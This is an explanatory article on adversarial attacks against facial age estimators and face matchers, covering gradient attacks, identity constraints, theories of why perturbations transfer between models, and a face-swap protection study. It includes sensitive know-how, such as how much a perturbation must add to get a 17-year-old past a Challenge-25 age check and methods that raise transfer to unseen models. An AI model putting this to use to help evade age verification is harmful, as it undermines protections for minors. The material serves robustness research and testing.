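# Attacking one facial attribute without changing identity: identity constraints and the transfer of adversarial examples

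## Age estimators, face matchers and what it means to keep identity

Given a photograph of a face, an age estimator predicts how old the person is, and a face matcher decides whether another photograph shows the same person. Other models predict gender or ethnicity, traits that researchers call soft biometrics because they describe people without identifying them. Most of these models are neural networks, which are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, changes to an input, usually small, that are chosen to make a model's output wrong. An attack on one facial attribute aims to change one output (the target attribute, such as age) without changing the others. Keeping the other outputs unchanged is the difficult part. A perturbation that adds ten years to the estimated age may also stop a face matcher from recognising the person, which makes the altered photograph useless for many purposes.

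### How an age estimator works, and how well

*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes a deployed age check as a chain. A detector finds the face, and a liveness component checks that the camera is seeing a living person rather than a print or a replayed video. An estimation model then outputs an age, and a policy layer turns the age into a decision. Perturbations target the estimation model, a function $f$ that takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and returns an age in years $f(x)$. Developers adjust the model's parameters on faces of known age until its outputs are close to the true ages. Some networks output the age directly, while others output a probability for every age and use the probability-weighted average as the estimate. The cues include skin texture, face shape and the ratios between parts of the face, according to a testing laboratory's account in *Facial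 age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem*, Biometric Update's trade-press report of a workshop.

Because age estimates are imprecise, age checks usually require an estimated age above the legal limit. Under the Challenge-25 policy, where the legal limit is 18, a shop or website accepts anyone whose estimated age is 25 or more and asks everyone else for further proof.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs a permanent evaluation of age estimators that is open to developers worldwide. Its main measure is mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and actual age. NIST (2026) also measures false positives, the share of people of a given age below the challenge age whom an algorithm places at or above it. In 2014 the most accurate algorithm had a mean error of 4.3 years and put 67% of people within five years of their actual age. *Face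 Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) found that the lowest mean error on the same database of visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years. The newest figures come from NIST's November 2026 update, as reported in Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*. The leading algorithm had a mean error of 2.3 years, with 71% of estimates within three years of actual age, on about 6.2 million visa photographs of people aged 0 to 90. Biometric Update computed those averages itself from NIST's results for each age, so they are only roughly comparable with the 3.1 years.

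Overall averages are of limited use for age checks, which matter most for people near the legal limit. The table gives results for five algorithms from Hanaoka and colleagues' tables, updated to August 2025. The error columns cover people aged 18 to 24. The last two columns show how many 17-year-olds each algorithm placed at or above a challenge age, using photographs from immigration offices.

| Algorithm | Error, mugshots (years) | Error, border webcam | Error, immigration office | Error, visa | 17-year-olds placed at 25+ | 17-year-olds placed at 28+ |
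|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| innovatrics-001 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| regula-000 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| idemia-001 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| yoti-003 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| hzailu-001 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 52.2% | 26.3% |

A lower average error doesn't guarantee fewer wrong passes. On the immigration-office photographs, innovatrics-001 has an average error of 2.3 years and idemia-001 has 2.6, yet innovatrics-001 places twice as many 17-year-olds at 25 or over. Wrong passes come from large overestimates, which are mostly not visible in an average. They also differ by sex. Among 14- to 17-year-olds, yoti-003 placed 0.8% of boys and 5.6% of girls at 25 or over.

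An attack that shifts age estimates by two or three years changes them by about as much as a good estimator's typical error. If the estimator correctly estimates a 17-year-old's age, the attack must add eight years to get them past a Challenge-25 check.

### How a face matcher works

A face matcher outputs no age and no name. It is a function $g$ that turns an image into an embedding, a vector that typically has a few hundred numbers. Developers train it so that photographs of one person produce vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, while photographs of different people point in different ones. To compare two images $a$ and $b$, the matcher computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

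$$s(a,b) = \frac{g(a)\cdot g(b)}{\|g(a)\|\,\|g(b)\|}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it does not depend on their lengths. The matcher accepts the pair as one person if $s(a,b)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, which the operator sets.

Two rates describe a matcher's accuracy at a given threshold. The true match rate is the share of same-person pairs that the matcher accepts, and the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts. Suppose a hypothetical matcher with a threshold of 0.30 accepts 970 of 1,000 same-person pairs and 100 of a million different-person pairs. Its true match rate is 97% and its false match rate is 0.01%. Raising the threshold never increases either rate, so a true match rate means little without the false match rate at the same threshold.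 Thresholds also don't carry over between matchers, because each network distributes its scores differently.

To test an attack, a tester can fix the match threshold on unaltered photographs at a stated false match rate, then substitute the attacked photographs and measure the true match rate again. The false match rate should also be remeasured, because a perturbation that pulled everyone's embedding in a common direction could make strangers match each other while the true match rate stayed high.

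### The attack formula and the gradient step

Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, so that the attacked image is $x+\delta$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attack may make, measured in a stated norm. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, no single pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Under the $L_2$ norm the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, which leaves room for a large change in a few places. With $y$ for the true age and $\mathcal{L}$ for a loss that grows as the estimate gets worse, the basic attack, in the form that Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*, give for classifiers in general, is

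$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves this approximately in one step. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image holds one number per pixel value: how fast the loss rises as that value rises. If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels, the best move within an $L_\infty$ budget would be to shift every value by the full $\epsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

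$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big)$$

The method is powerful because tiny effects add up. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels holds 37,632 values. Suppose that changing one value by one level out of 255 moves the estimated age by 0.0001 years on average. Changing every value by four levels, each in the direction that raises the estimate, would then add about 15 years, and a person would have trouble seeing the difference.

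Real networks bend over that distance, so the slope at the original image soon stops being a good guide. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by repeating a smaller step of size $\alpha$:

$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,255]}\Big(x + \operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x_k}\mathcal{L}(f(x_k),y)) - x\big)\Big)$$

Each round computes the gradient at the current image $x_k$ and takes the step. The inner clip then keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of its value in the original photograph, and the outer clip keeps the result a valid image.

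The loss determines whether the attack raises or lowers the estimated age. An attack that increases the squared error follows the gradient $2(f(x)-y)\nabla f(x)$, which pushes the estimate further in the direction it was already wrong and is zero if the estimate is exactly right. To raise the estimate, an attacker instead picks a higher target age $t$ and minimises $(f(x+\delta)-t)^2$ by stepping against its gradient. Neither loss accounts for identity. An identity constraint adds a term or rule that limits how far the attack may move the face's embedding, or that requires the face still to match.

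Computing a gradient requires white-box access, meaning full access to the model's parameters. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, but can train a surrogate model to imitate them, run FGSM or PGD on the surrogate, and use the result against the target. This can work because perturbations often transfer from one model to another. Zhe and colleagues also consider a no-box setting, in which the attacker doesn't see the outputs either.

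An unseen model is used to test an attack but not to make it. In this field, the age estimator and the matcher can each be seen or unseen. If an attack uses a matcher to limit the damage to identity and is then scored with the same matcher, a good score shows that the optimisation worked. It is weak evidence that any other matcher, including the one a border agency or bank runs, would still recognise the person.

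### Three senses of keeping identity

Keeping identity can mean that the matcher still accepts the pair, that people still see the same person, or that the embedding has barely changed. It is easier than one might expect for an attack to meet one of these criteria and fail another.

The perturbation budget mostly determines what people see. If no pixel value changes by more than a few levels, the photograph looks the same to viewers, so they will recognise the person. However, a matcher's embedding can change a lot in response to changes nobody notices. Visible edits such as makeup or generated wrinkles can have the opposite result, with a matcher accepting a face that a human viewer is unsure about.

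A matcher can still accept a pair of photographs after an attack has moved the embedding of one of them. Suppose a matcher has a similarity threshold of 0.30, and a passport photograph and a new photograph of the same person score 0.62. Perturbing the new photograph to change its estimated age lowers the score to 0.41. The pair still matches, though it has lost a third of its similarity. If a stronger attack lowers the score to 0.27, the matcher rejects the pair. The 0.41 case would count as a complete success in a study that reports match rates, but as damage in one that reports identity drift, meaning how far the attack moved the embedding from its original position.

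A similarity score of 0.62 corresponds to an angle of 51.7° between the two embeddings, and the threshold of 0.30 corresponds to 72.5°. If the attack turns the embedding of the new photograph by less than the difference, 20.9°, the pair must still match, whatever the direction of the turn. The match is therefore guaranteed if the attacked photograph scores about 0.935 or more against its unattacked version. Greater drift may break the match, depending on whether it points away from the embedding of the passport photograph. For this pair, then, requiring low drift is stricter than requiring a match.

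But the margin differs from pair to pair. A pair that starts at a similarity of 0.33, perhaps because one photograph is old or badly lit, has a margin of less than 2°. An attack with a small average drift can still stop many such pairs from matching, so match rates are useful alongside average similarities.

The result also depends on which photograph the tester compares with the attacked one. If it is the original, the score before the attack is exactly 1, and the embedding can turn by 72.5° before the matcher rejects it. A different photograph of the same person, as at a passport gate, makes a stricter test, and in the example it left only 20.9°. An attack could therefore pass every comparison with the original and fail a large share of realistic ones.

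### Who wants an attack that keeps identity

People who want to hide an attribute have the clearest need for an attack that preserves identity. Zhe and colleagues describe a door system that recognises people to let them in and also estimates their age and gender without telling them. A visitor may want to fool the gender estimator but still be recognised. Similarly, someone who has to supply a photograph for later matching may not want software to estimate their age from it.

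Whether someone evading an age check needs to preserve identity depends on the check. Hanaoka and colleagues note that age estimation can run without storing a photograph or anything derived from it. Such a check has no second face to compare, so an evader has no reason to preserve identity. Identity matters when the service also compares the face with an identity document or an earlier account photo. Evaders can also use simpler methods than gradient-based attacks. At the workshop that Biometric Update covered, a researcher from the vendor Cognitec pointed out that estimators tend to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate older people's, and that a low-quality photograph pushes the estimate further towards the average. Such a photograph may be enough to get a teenager past an age estimator, but it is a poor way to satisfy a face matcher.

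An attacker using a pixel-level perturbation must control the file that reaches the model, which is plausible for an uploaded photograph but much less so for a supervised live camera. Makeup works on a live camera, and the liveness check offers little protection against it because someone made up to look older is still a living person with a real face.

Developers of both kinds of system want these attacks for testing. Those who build age estimators want to know how small a change can push a 17-year-old's estimated age over the challenge age, and those who build matchers want to know whether photographs that people have altered for some other purpose will still match. Standard benchmarks don't measure either. Hanaoka and colleagues state that their evaluation does not measure the effects of disguises, cosmetics or other presentation attacks, so every accuracy figure in the table above is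 for photographs that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had tried to tamper with.

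## Why a perturbation made for one model fools another

A perturbation made on a surrogate often works on other models too, even though its tens of thousands of tiny changes are tuned to the surrogate's parameters. A network with different parameters might have responded to them as weakly as it does to random noise. How much of the effect carries over depends largely on the angle between the two networks' gradients.

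### How much of the effect carries over

Write $L$ for the attacked model's loss and $\hat L$ for the surrogate's. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the attacked model's loss by about $\delta\cdot\nabla L$. The attacker can't compute $\nabla L$ and uses the surrogate's gradient instead. Within an $L_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the step that raises $\hat L$ fastest is $\delta = \epsilon\,\nabla\hat L/\|\nabla\hat L\|$. Substituting it gives the effect on the attacked model:

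$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat L\cdot\nabla L}{\|\nabla\hat L\|} = \epsilon\,\|\nabla L\|\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives this result and points out that a white-box attacker would gain $\epsilon\|\nabla L\|$, so $\cos\theta$ is the fraction of that gain the transferred perturbation achieves.

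The formula works for any smooth output, so it can be applied to the estimated age instead of the loss. Suppose two age estimators use only two pixel values. The first has the gradient $(3,4)$, so its estimate rises by 3 years per unit of the first value and 4 years per unit of the second. The other has the gradient $(4,3)$. A step of length 1 along the first gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which adds $0.6\times3+0.8\times4=5$ years to the first estimate and $0.6\times4+0.8\times3=4.8$ years to the second. The cosine between the gradients is $24/25$, or 0.96, so 96% of the gain transfers.

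Under an $L_\infty$ budget, only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter. FGSM would raise both pixel values by $\epsilon$, which is also the best step against the second estimator, and both estimates would rise by $7\epsilon$ years. The gradients of real models differ in sign at many pixel values. If every entry of the attacked model's gradient had the same size, a surrogate that matched its sign on 55% of the pixel values would achieve 10% of the white-box gain, because the changes to the other 45% would cancel most of the gain from the matching ones.

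A transferred perturbation with ten percent of the white-box effect still does far more than chance would. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and in that many dimensions two random directions are almost exactly at right angles. Their root-mean-square cosine is $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, about 0.0026, so a cosine of 0.1 is nearly 39 times larger. If a white-box perturbation adds 30 years to an age estimate, a transferred perturbation of the same length at a cosine of 0.1 adds 3 years, while random noise of that length typically moves the estimate by less than a month in either direction.

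The formula also separates the attacked model's sensitivity, $\|\nabla L\|$, from $\cos\theta$, which depends on both the surrogate and the attacked model. An attack can therefore fail on a very sensitive model because the surrogate was a poor match for it. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) warns against reading a low transfer rate as evidence that the attacked model is robust.

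### Testing the formula

Demontis and colleagues tested these predictions on handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST, a standard set of digit images. They trained the attacked models on 5,900 digits and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones, never queried the attacked models, and repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data. The models included linear classifiers, small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). They trained a version of each with weak regularisation and another with strong regularisation, a penalty during training that favours simpler, smoother functions.

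Pairs with a higher gradient cosine had a higher ratio of black-box to white-box error. In these pairs, the perturbation made on the surrogate was also more similar to the one a white-box attacker would have made. Both correlations were statistically significant, and the main findings also held for Android malware detectors. However, an attacker can't use the cosine to choose a surrogate, because computing it requires the attacked model's gradient.

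An attacker can make the surrogate's loss smoother by regularising it more strongly. In the digit test, attacks made on strongly regularised surrogates transferred better than those made on weakly regularised ones for every learning algorithm, even with only a fifth of the surrogate training data. A complicated surrogate has a bumpy loss, with peaks that depend on the particular photographs or digits in its training set. A gradient attack tends to climb the nearest peak, and a model trained on other data may have no peak there. Regularising the attacked model, by contrast, hinders the attacker, because it shrinks $\|\nabla L\|$ and so limits how much a perturbation can raise the loss.

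Perturbations can also transfer to models with no gradient to align with, such as random forests. On the digits, perturbations made for the other models fooled random forests easily. One tree branched on whether a pixel value was above 0.002, and the perturbation had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

### Near-linear networks and shared directions

The oldest current explanation for why separately trained networks have aligned gradients starts from the observation that modern networks are built from nearly linear parts. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples, which researchers had at first blamed on extreme nonlinearity and overfitting, because it lets the tiny changes of an FGSM step add up. The direction of the perturbation then matters, rather than the exact point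 it reaches. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), different models end up learning similar functions, so a direction that works on one has a good chance of working on another.

In experiments on MNIST by Goodfellow and colleagues, a single FGSM step made a maxout network (a type of near-linear network) misclassify 89.4% of digits. They then trained a second network partly on adversarial examples, a defence known as adversarial training. Perturbations made on the ordinary network produced a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, and perturbations made on the adversarially trained network produced a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one. Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. This fits the claim about direction, since noise has an expected dot product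 of zero with any gradient. However, the perturbation budget was a quarter of the full brightness range, so the change was quite visible.

There is a good objection to taking this account literally. A ReLU network, a common type, is exactly linear only within each of a huge number of small regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many of these regions, more than lines in random directions did. The paper also notes that the argument doesn't need exact linearity, only a gradient that stays roughly constant along the line, which is all the alignment formula assumes.

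To find out how many separate directions fool a model, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, searched for mutually perpendicular perturbations that each caused an error. If every such direction must have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient, there can be at most $1/\alpha^2$ of them, because their squared cosines can't add up to more than 1. For example, if a cosine of 0.2 is enough to cause an error, there is room for 25 directions. The more directions each model has, the more likely two models are to share some.

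With two fully connected networks on MNIST, they found an average of 44.28 such directions per digit, of which 24.87 transferred. Random perturbations from the space these directions span fooled the network they came from 99% of the time and the other network 89% of the time. Between two convolutional networks, the kind then used for most image tasks, only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred. The perturbations were also large, since a length of 5 on a 28-by-28 image is equivalent to changing every pixel by 18% of the brightness range.

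Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far a digit has to move before each model's prediction changes. Along an adversarial direction, the decision boundaries of two ordinary networks were 0.32 apart on average, while the nearer boundary was 1.64 from the digit. So a perturbation that goes a little past the first boundary will usually cross the second. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap only to 0.63.

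The pattern isn't universal. On a modified version of MNIST, perturbations failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models, so two accurate but fragile models can have different weaknesses. Evidence from photographs is also limited. *PubDef* (2023) examined 264 perturbations of each of three images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found some evidence of a shared low-dimensional space, but only among robustly trained surrogate models.

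### Patterns that predict the answer but that people can't see

Alignment and shared directions describe what transfer looks like and leave open where the similarity comes from. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace it to the training data. They define a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. With the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst perturbation within the budget:

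$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\phi(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with that label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive feature, whether or not it is robust. If photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, separately trained networks will tend to learn them, and a perturbation that reverses those patterns will mislead all of them.

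To test this, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random new class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as ships, for example. The researchers then trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. Only the perturbations consistently linked the images to their labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs.

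Gabriel Goh showed in a response to the paper that a little information about the visible objects may have leaked into that training set. Another version of the experiment largely rules this out as the explanation. It assigned every image of one class to the same wrong class, so a network relying on visible shapes would learn to give wrong answers. The network trained on these images still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version of the experiment and 64.4% in the second.

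In a further test, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on a relabelled set of the second type, made with a standard network called ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from this set were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's perturbations. The theory predicts this correlation, but five architectures are only modest evidence for it.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that don't transfer and from which a network can't learn to classify anything. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist, so non-robust features aren't the only source of adversarial examples. But these cases fit their account of transfer fairly well, since the perturbations that exploit one network's quirks are the ones that don't transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) makes the more basic challenge of disputing whether patterns extracted from supervised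 classifiers should count as useful features.

None of these experiments involved faces, but the account gives a plausible reason to expect transfer between age estimators. Skin texture is among their main cues, and a perturbation of a few brightness levels can alter fine texture. Estimators trained on similar photographs would probably rely on skin texture in similar ways.

### Crowded representations

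More recent work looks for the cause inside the network. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The cost is interference. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and the unit direction $v_i$, then reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations. On normal images few features are active at once and the sum stays small. A perturbation can activate many unrelated features a little, in a combination that no photograph would produce, and the leakage adds up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that this is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and that it explains why perturbations look like noise.

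In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in small synthetic networks where they could calculate the best perturbation from the overlaps. PGD's perturbations had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, so that nothing had to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

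To test transfer, researchers trained networks from different random starting points and varied how strongly the input features were correlated. When the features were independent, each network arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When the features were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When all the features were correlated, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. On this view, the statistics of the data push separate networks towards the same overlaps between features, and so towards the same weaknesses.

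Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer only in the synthetic networks. On image classifiers, they tested whether the overlaps predicted which other class scores a perturbation would change. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they compressed the ten classes into two dimensions and 0.16 when they used ten dimensions. The compression also cut accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%, although heavy regularisation without compression produced a correlation of 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but don't claim that it is necessary.

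Stevinson and colleagues agree with Ilyas and colleagues that the data makes models alike, but they disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to the pattern in the image, which a small change can reverse. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern could be robust in a network that represented it along its own direction. If Stevinson and colleagues are right, larger representations should reduce fragility in some cases, whereas a pattern that is fragile in the data would remain so in a network of any size. Each explanation could be true of different perturbations.

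Networks can behave alike even when their activations look different. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks that compute the same function using different internal representations. The first outputs $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is now its whole internal representation of the image. The second uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and compensates with the weights $Q^\top w$. Any change to the pixels has the same effect on both. But if the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the representation, the effect is $w\cdot\delta$ on the first network and $w\cdot Q\delta$ on the second. When $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and the attack is the best one for the first network, the ratio of the second effect to the first averages zero, with a variance of $1/H$. In 512 dimensions, the effect on the second network would typically be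 about 4% as large, and half the time it would be in the wrong direction.

In a test on ten image classifiers with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, perturbations of the pixels fooled new networks about as often as the networks they were made on, or slightly less often. Perturbations inserted at an internal layer mostly failed to transfer, though they occasionally succeeded at the earliest layer.

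An attacker who submits a photograph can change its pixels but can't directly change a face matcher's embeddings. Embeddings from different matchers can't be meaningfully compared, but matching depends only on the cosine similarity between embeddings from the same matcher. Rotating all of a matcher's embeddings changes their values and leaves every similarity the same, so two matchers can have numerically unrelated embeddings and still both lose the match on the same perturbed photograph.

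### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. Targeted attacks usually transfer less well because they must raise one class's score above all the others on the unseen model. Suppose that model gives an image a score of 2.0 for the correct class, 0.5 for the class the attacker wants and 1.2 for a third class. The attacker's perturbation makes the desired class win on the surrogate, but only part of the effect carries over to the unseen model, where the scores become 1.4, 1.2 and 1.5. The unseen model now outputs the third class, so the perturbation works as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one.

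Such side effects are normal. When Stevinson and colleagues perturbed a picture of a truck so that a model classified it as a car, the perturbation also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses. Another model with somewhat different overlaps will have different side effects. The difficulty can almost disappear when the models are near-copies of each other. Gupta and colleagues' targeted pixel attacks transferred well among networks that differed only in their random seed.

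How hard it is to transfer an attack to another age estimator depends on the attacker's goal. To get a 17-year-old past a Challenge-25 check, the perturbation only has to raise the estimated age enough, and overshooting does little harm. Making an unseen estimator output an age close to 30 is harder, because the attacker has to know what fraction of the increase will carry over and can't measure it without seeing that estimator's outputs.

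### How attackers raise the transfer rate

Using the whole perturbation budget helps an attack transfer. Some attacks stop at the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, so the image lands just past the surrogate's decision boundary and may not cross those of other models. Demontis and colleagues instead maximize the surrogate's confidence in the wrong answer within the budget. They also start the search from more than one point to avoid poor local maxima.

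Momentum smooths the path of an iterative attack. In place of the current gradient, each step uses a running total:

$$m_{k+1} = \mu\,m_k + \frac{\nabla_{x_k}\hat L}{\|\nabla_{x_k}\hat L\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(m_{k+1})$$

The perturbation is then clipped to the budget as usual. The constant $\mu$, often set to 1, controls how much weight earlier slopes get. A slope that recurs at every step accumulates, while one that keeps changing sign cancels out. The changing slopes are more likely to come from bumps specific to the surrogate's loss, so removing them should leave a direction that more models share.

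Input variation applies the same idea to the image. Before computing each gradient, the attack randomly resizes, shifts or masks the image so that the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions. For shifts, the attack can instead blur the gradient with a fixed kernel, which approximates averaging the gradients of many shifted copies. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, cites many variants that blend in other images, change the artistic style, mask patches or mix frequencies.

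Attackers can also use several surrogates at once and add up their losses. A simplified model shows what this can achieve. Suppose that every network's gradient has length 1 and consists of a part that all networks share and a part peculiar to that network, with the peculiar parts at right angles to everything else. If the shared part makes up a fraction $\rho$ of the squared length, one surrogate has a cosine of $\rho$ with the attacked model. Averaging $m$ surrogates keeps the shared part and shrinks the rest, which gives

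$$\cos\theta = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/m}}$$

With $\rho=0.1$, one surrogate gives a cosine of 0.10, eight give 0.22, and adding more never raises it above 0.32. With $\rho=0.9$, going from one surrogate to seven raises the cosine only from 0.90 to 0.94, which may be why Gupta and colleagues saw no benefit from attacking up to seven of their near-identical networks together. An ensemble helps most when its members differ from one another but still share something with the attacked model.

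Transfer also depends on the choice of surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained networks are consistently better surrogates than ordinary ones. It attributes this to their reliance on larger, more meaningful parts of the image, which other networks also use. Defending one model this way can therefore help attackers fool others. Perturbations also transferred strongly between closely related architectures without any adversarial training, for example from a small to a large version of the same network family.

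### What published transfer rates depend on

The rates from 2014 to 2019 given above come from digits and small photographs and are outdated for present models. Newer work casts doubt on whether an attack has a single transfer rate. In tests of software that detects faked images, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* found that success depended heavily on the pairing of surrogate and attacked detector. Shared pretraining, where both detectors start from the same general-purpose network, was strongly associated with transfer. A shared backbone mattered more for one attack, while pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The study did not measure gradients, so it doesn't show whether shared pretraining works by aligning them.

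*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) criticizes most published tests for using surrogates and attacked models with overlapping training data. A real attacker often doesn't know what data the attacked model was trained on. If transfer comes from patterns in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, then overlap probably inflates the reported transfer rates. Demontis and colleagues used separate samples, but drew them from the same collection of digits. Someone who trains a surrogate age estimator on public celebrity photographs can't be sure that a commercial estimator was trained on similar data.

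### Transfer to unseen face swappers

The strongest recent result on faces comes from an attack meant to protect people from face swapping, in which software puts the face from one person's photograph on someone else's body. Many face swappers accept any face without further training. They use a face recognition network to compute an embedding of the face, then generate a new image from it. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) perturbs the photograph so that the swapper extracts the wrong identity.

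They used no swappers as surrogates. Instead, they attacked eight face matchers trained with ArcFace, a common training method. These covered four sizes of network and two training datasets. Writing $g_i$ for the embedding function of matcher $i$, the basic objective is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{8}\cos\big(g_i(x),\,g_i(x+\delta)\big)$$

The attack aims to maximize identity drift on all eight matchers together, whereas an attribute attack needs to minimize it. The cosine is at its maximum of 1 when $\delta=0$, so the gradient there is zero and the search has to start from a small nonzero change. The budget was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five brightness levels out of 255. The full attack also changes the portrait's lighting, which doesn't count towards the budget, and blurs the gradient with a kernel that adapts to the image to leave less visible texture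 in smooth areas.

For the test, they made swaps from 1,000 celebrity photographs. A separate matcher then compared each swapped image with all 1,000 originals. The attack counted as successful if the person in the source photograph was not the top match. The similarity scores in the table come from Amazon's commercial face comparison service and run from 0 to 100.

| Face swapper | Source not ranked first, no attack | Best earlier attack | Lyu and colleagues | Amazon similarity, before and after |
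|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaGAN | 1.6% | 37.5% | 79.6% | 69.7 → 13.7 |
| SimSwap | 0.7% | 9.6% | 69.9% | 69.3 → 14.9 |
| FaceShifter | 0.9% | 15.7% | 81.1% | 70.6 → 11.3 |
| DiffSwap | 44.8% | 79.4% | 97.0% | 40.5 → 7.4 |

DiffSwap lost the source identity in 44.8% of cases with no attack, so only part of the attack's success on it is due to the perturbation. On the other three swappers, nearly all of the effect is due to the perturbation. A fifth swapper, Diffface, gave a success rate in the same range. The Amazon scores are useful because the service is unrelated to the surrogates, whereas the matcher used for ranking is another ArcFace model.

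Further tests on MegaGAN show which parts of the method produce the transfer. Removing the gradient blurring cut the success rate from 79.6% to 16.3%, below the 53.6% reached by changing the lighting alone. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to poor local optima, in line with Demontis and colleagues' findings on bumpy losses. With the blurring, pixel changes alone reached 44.4% at the standard budget and 62.8% at a budget of 0.05.

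Adding face swappers to the surrogate models cut the attack's success rate to 50.2%. Face swappers vary a lot in design, while the recognition networks inside them are fairly similar. The added swappers therefore apparently made the perturbation target features that the attacked swapper lacked.

The earlier attacks in the comparison had a budget of 0.05 but couldn't change the lighting, so neither they nor the new attack was more restricted in every respect. In a study with 72 participants, 34.5% of ratings for the new attack's images were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of noticeable artefacts. The figure was 7.4% for unaltered photographs, and 61.1% and 74.1% for the two strongest earlier attacks. Part of the high transfer rate therefore comes from changes that people can see.

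## Why an attack on age can reach identity

Cross-task transfer occurs when a perturbation made for one task affects a model, or part of a model, that does another. An attack on estimated age can interfere with identity matching this way for three reasons. The age estimator and the face matcher may be two outputs of one network, or they may be separate networks that respond to the same patterns in the image. The matcher may also use signs of age as evidence of who someone is, so that making a face look older lowers its similarity to the person's other photographs.

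Most of the evidence for these routes is indirect. Few experiments have directly tested a face matcher after an attack on a facial attribute, and the ones described below attacked gender rather than age.

### Two heads on one backbone

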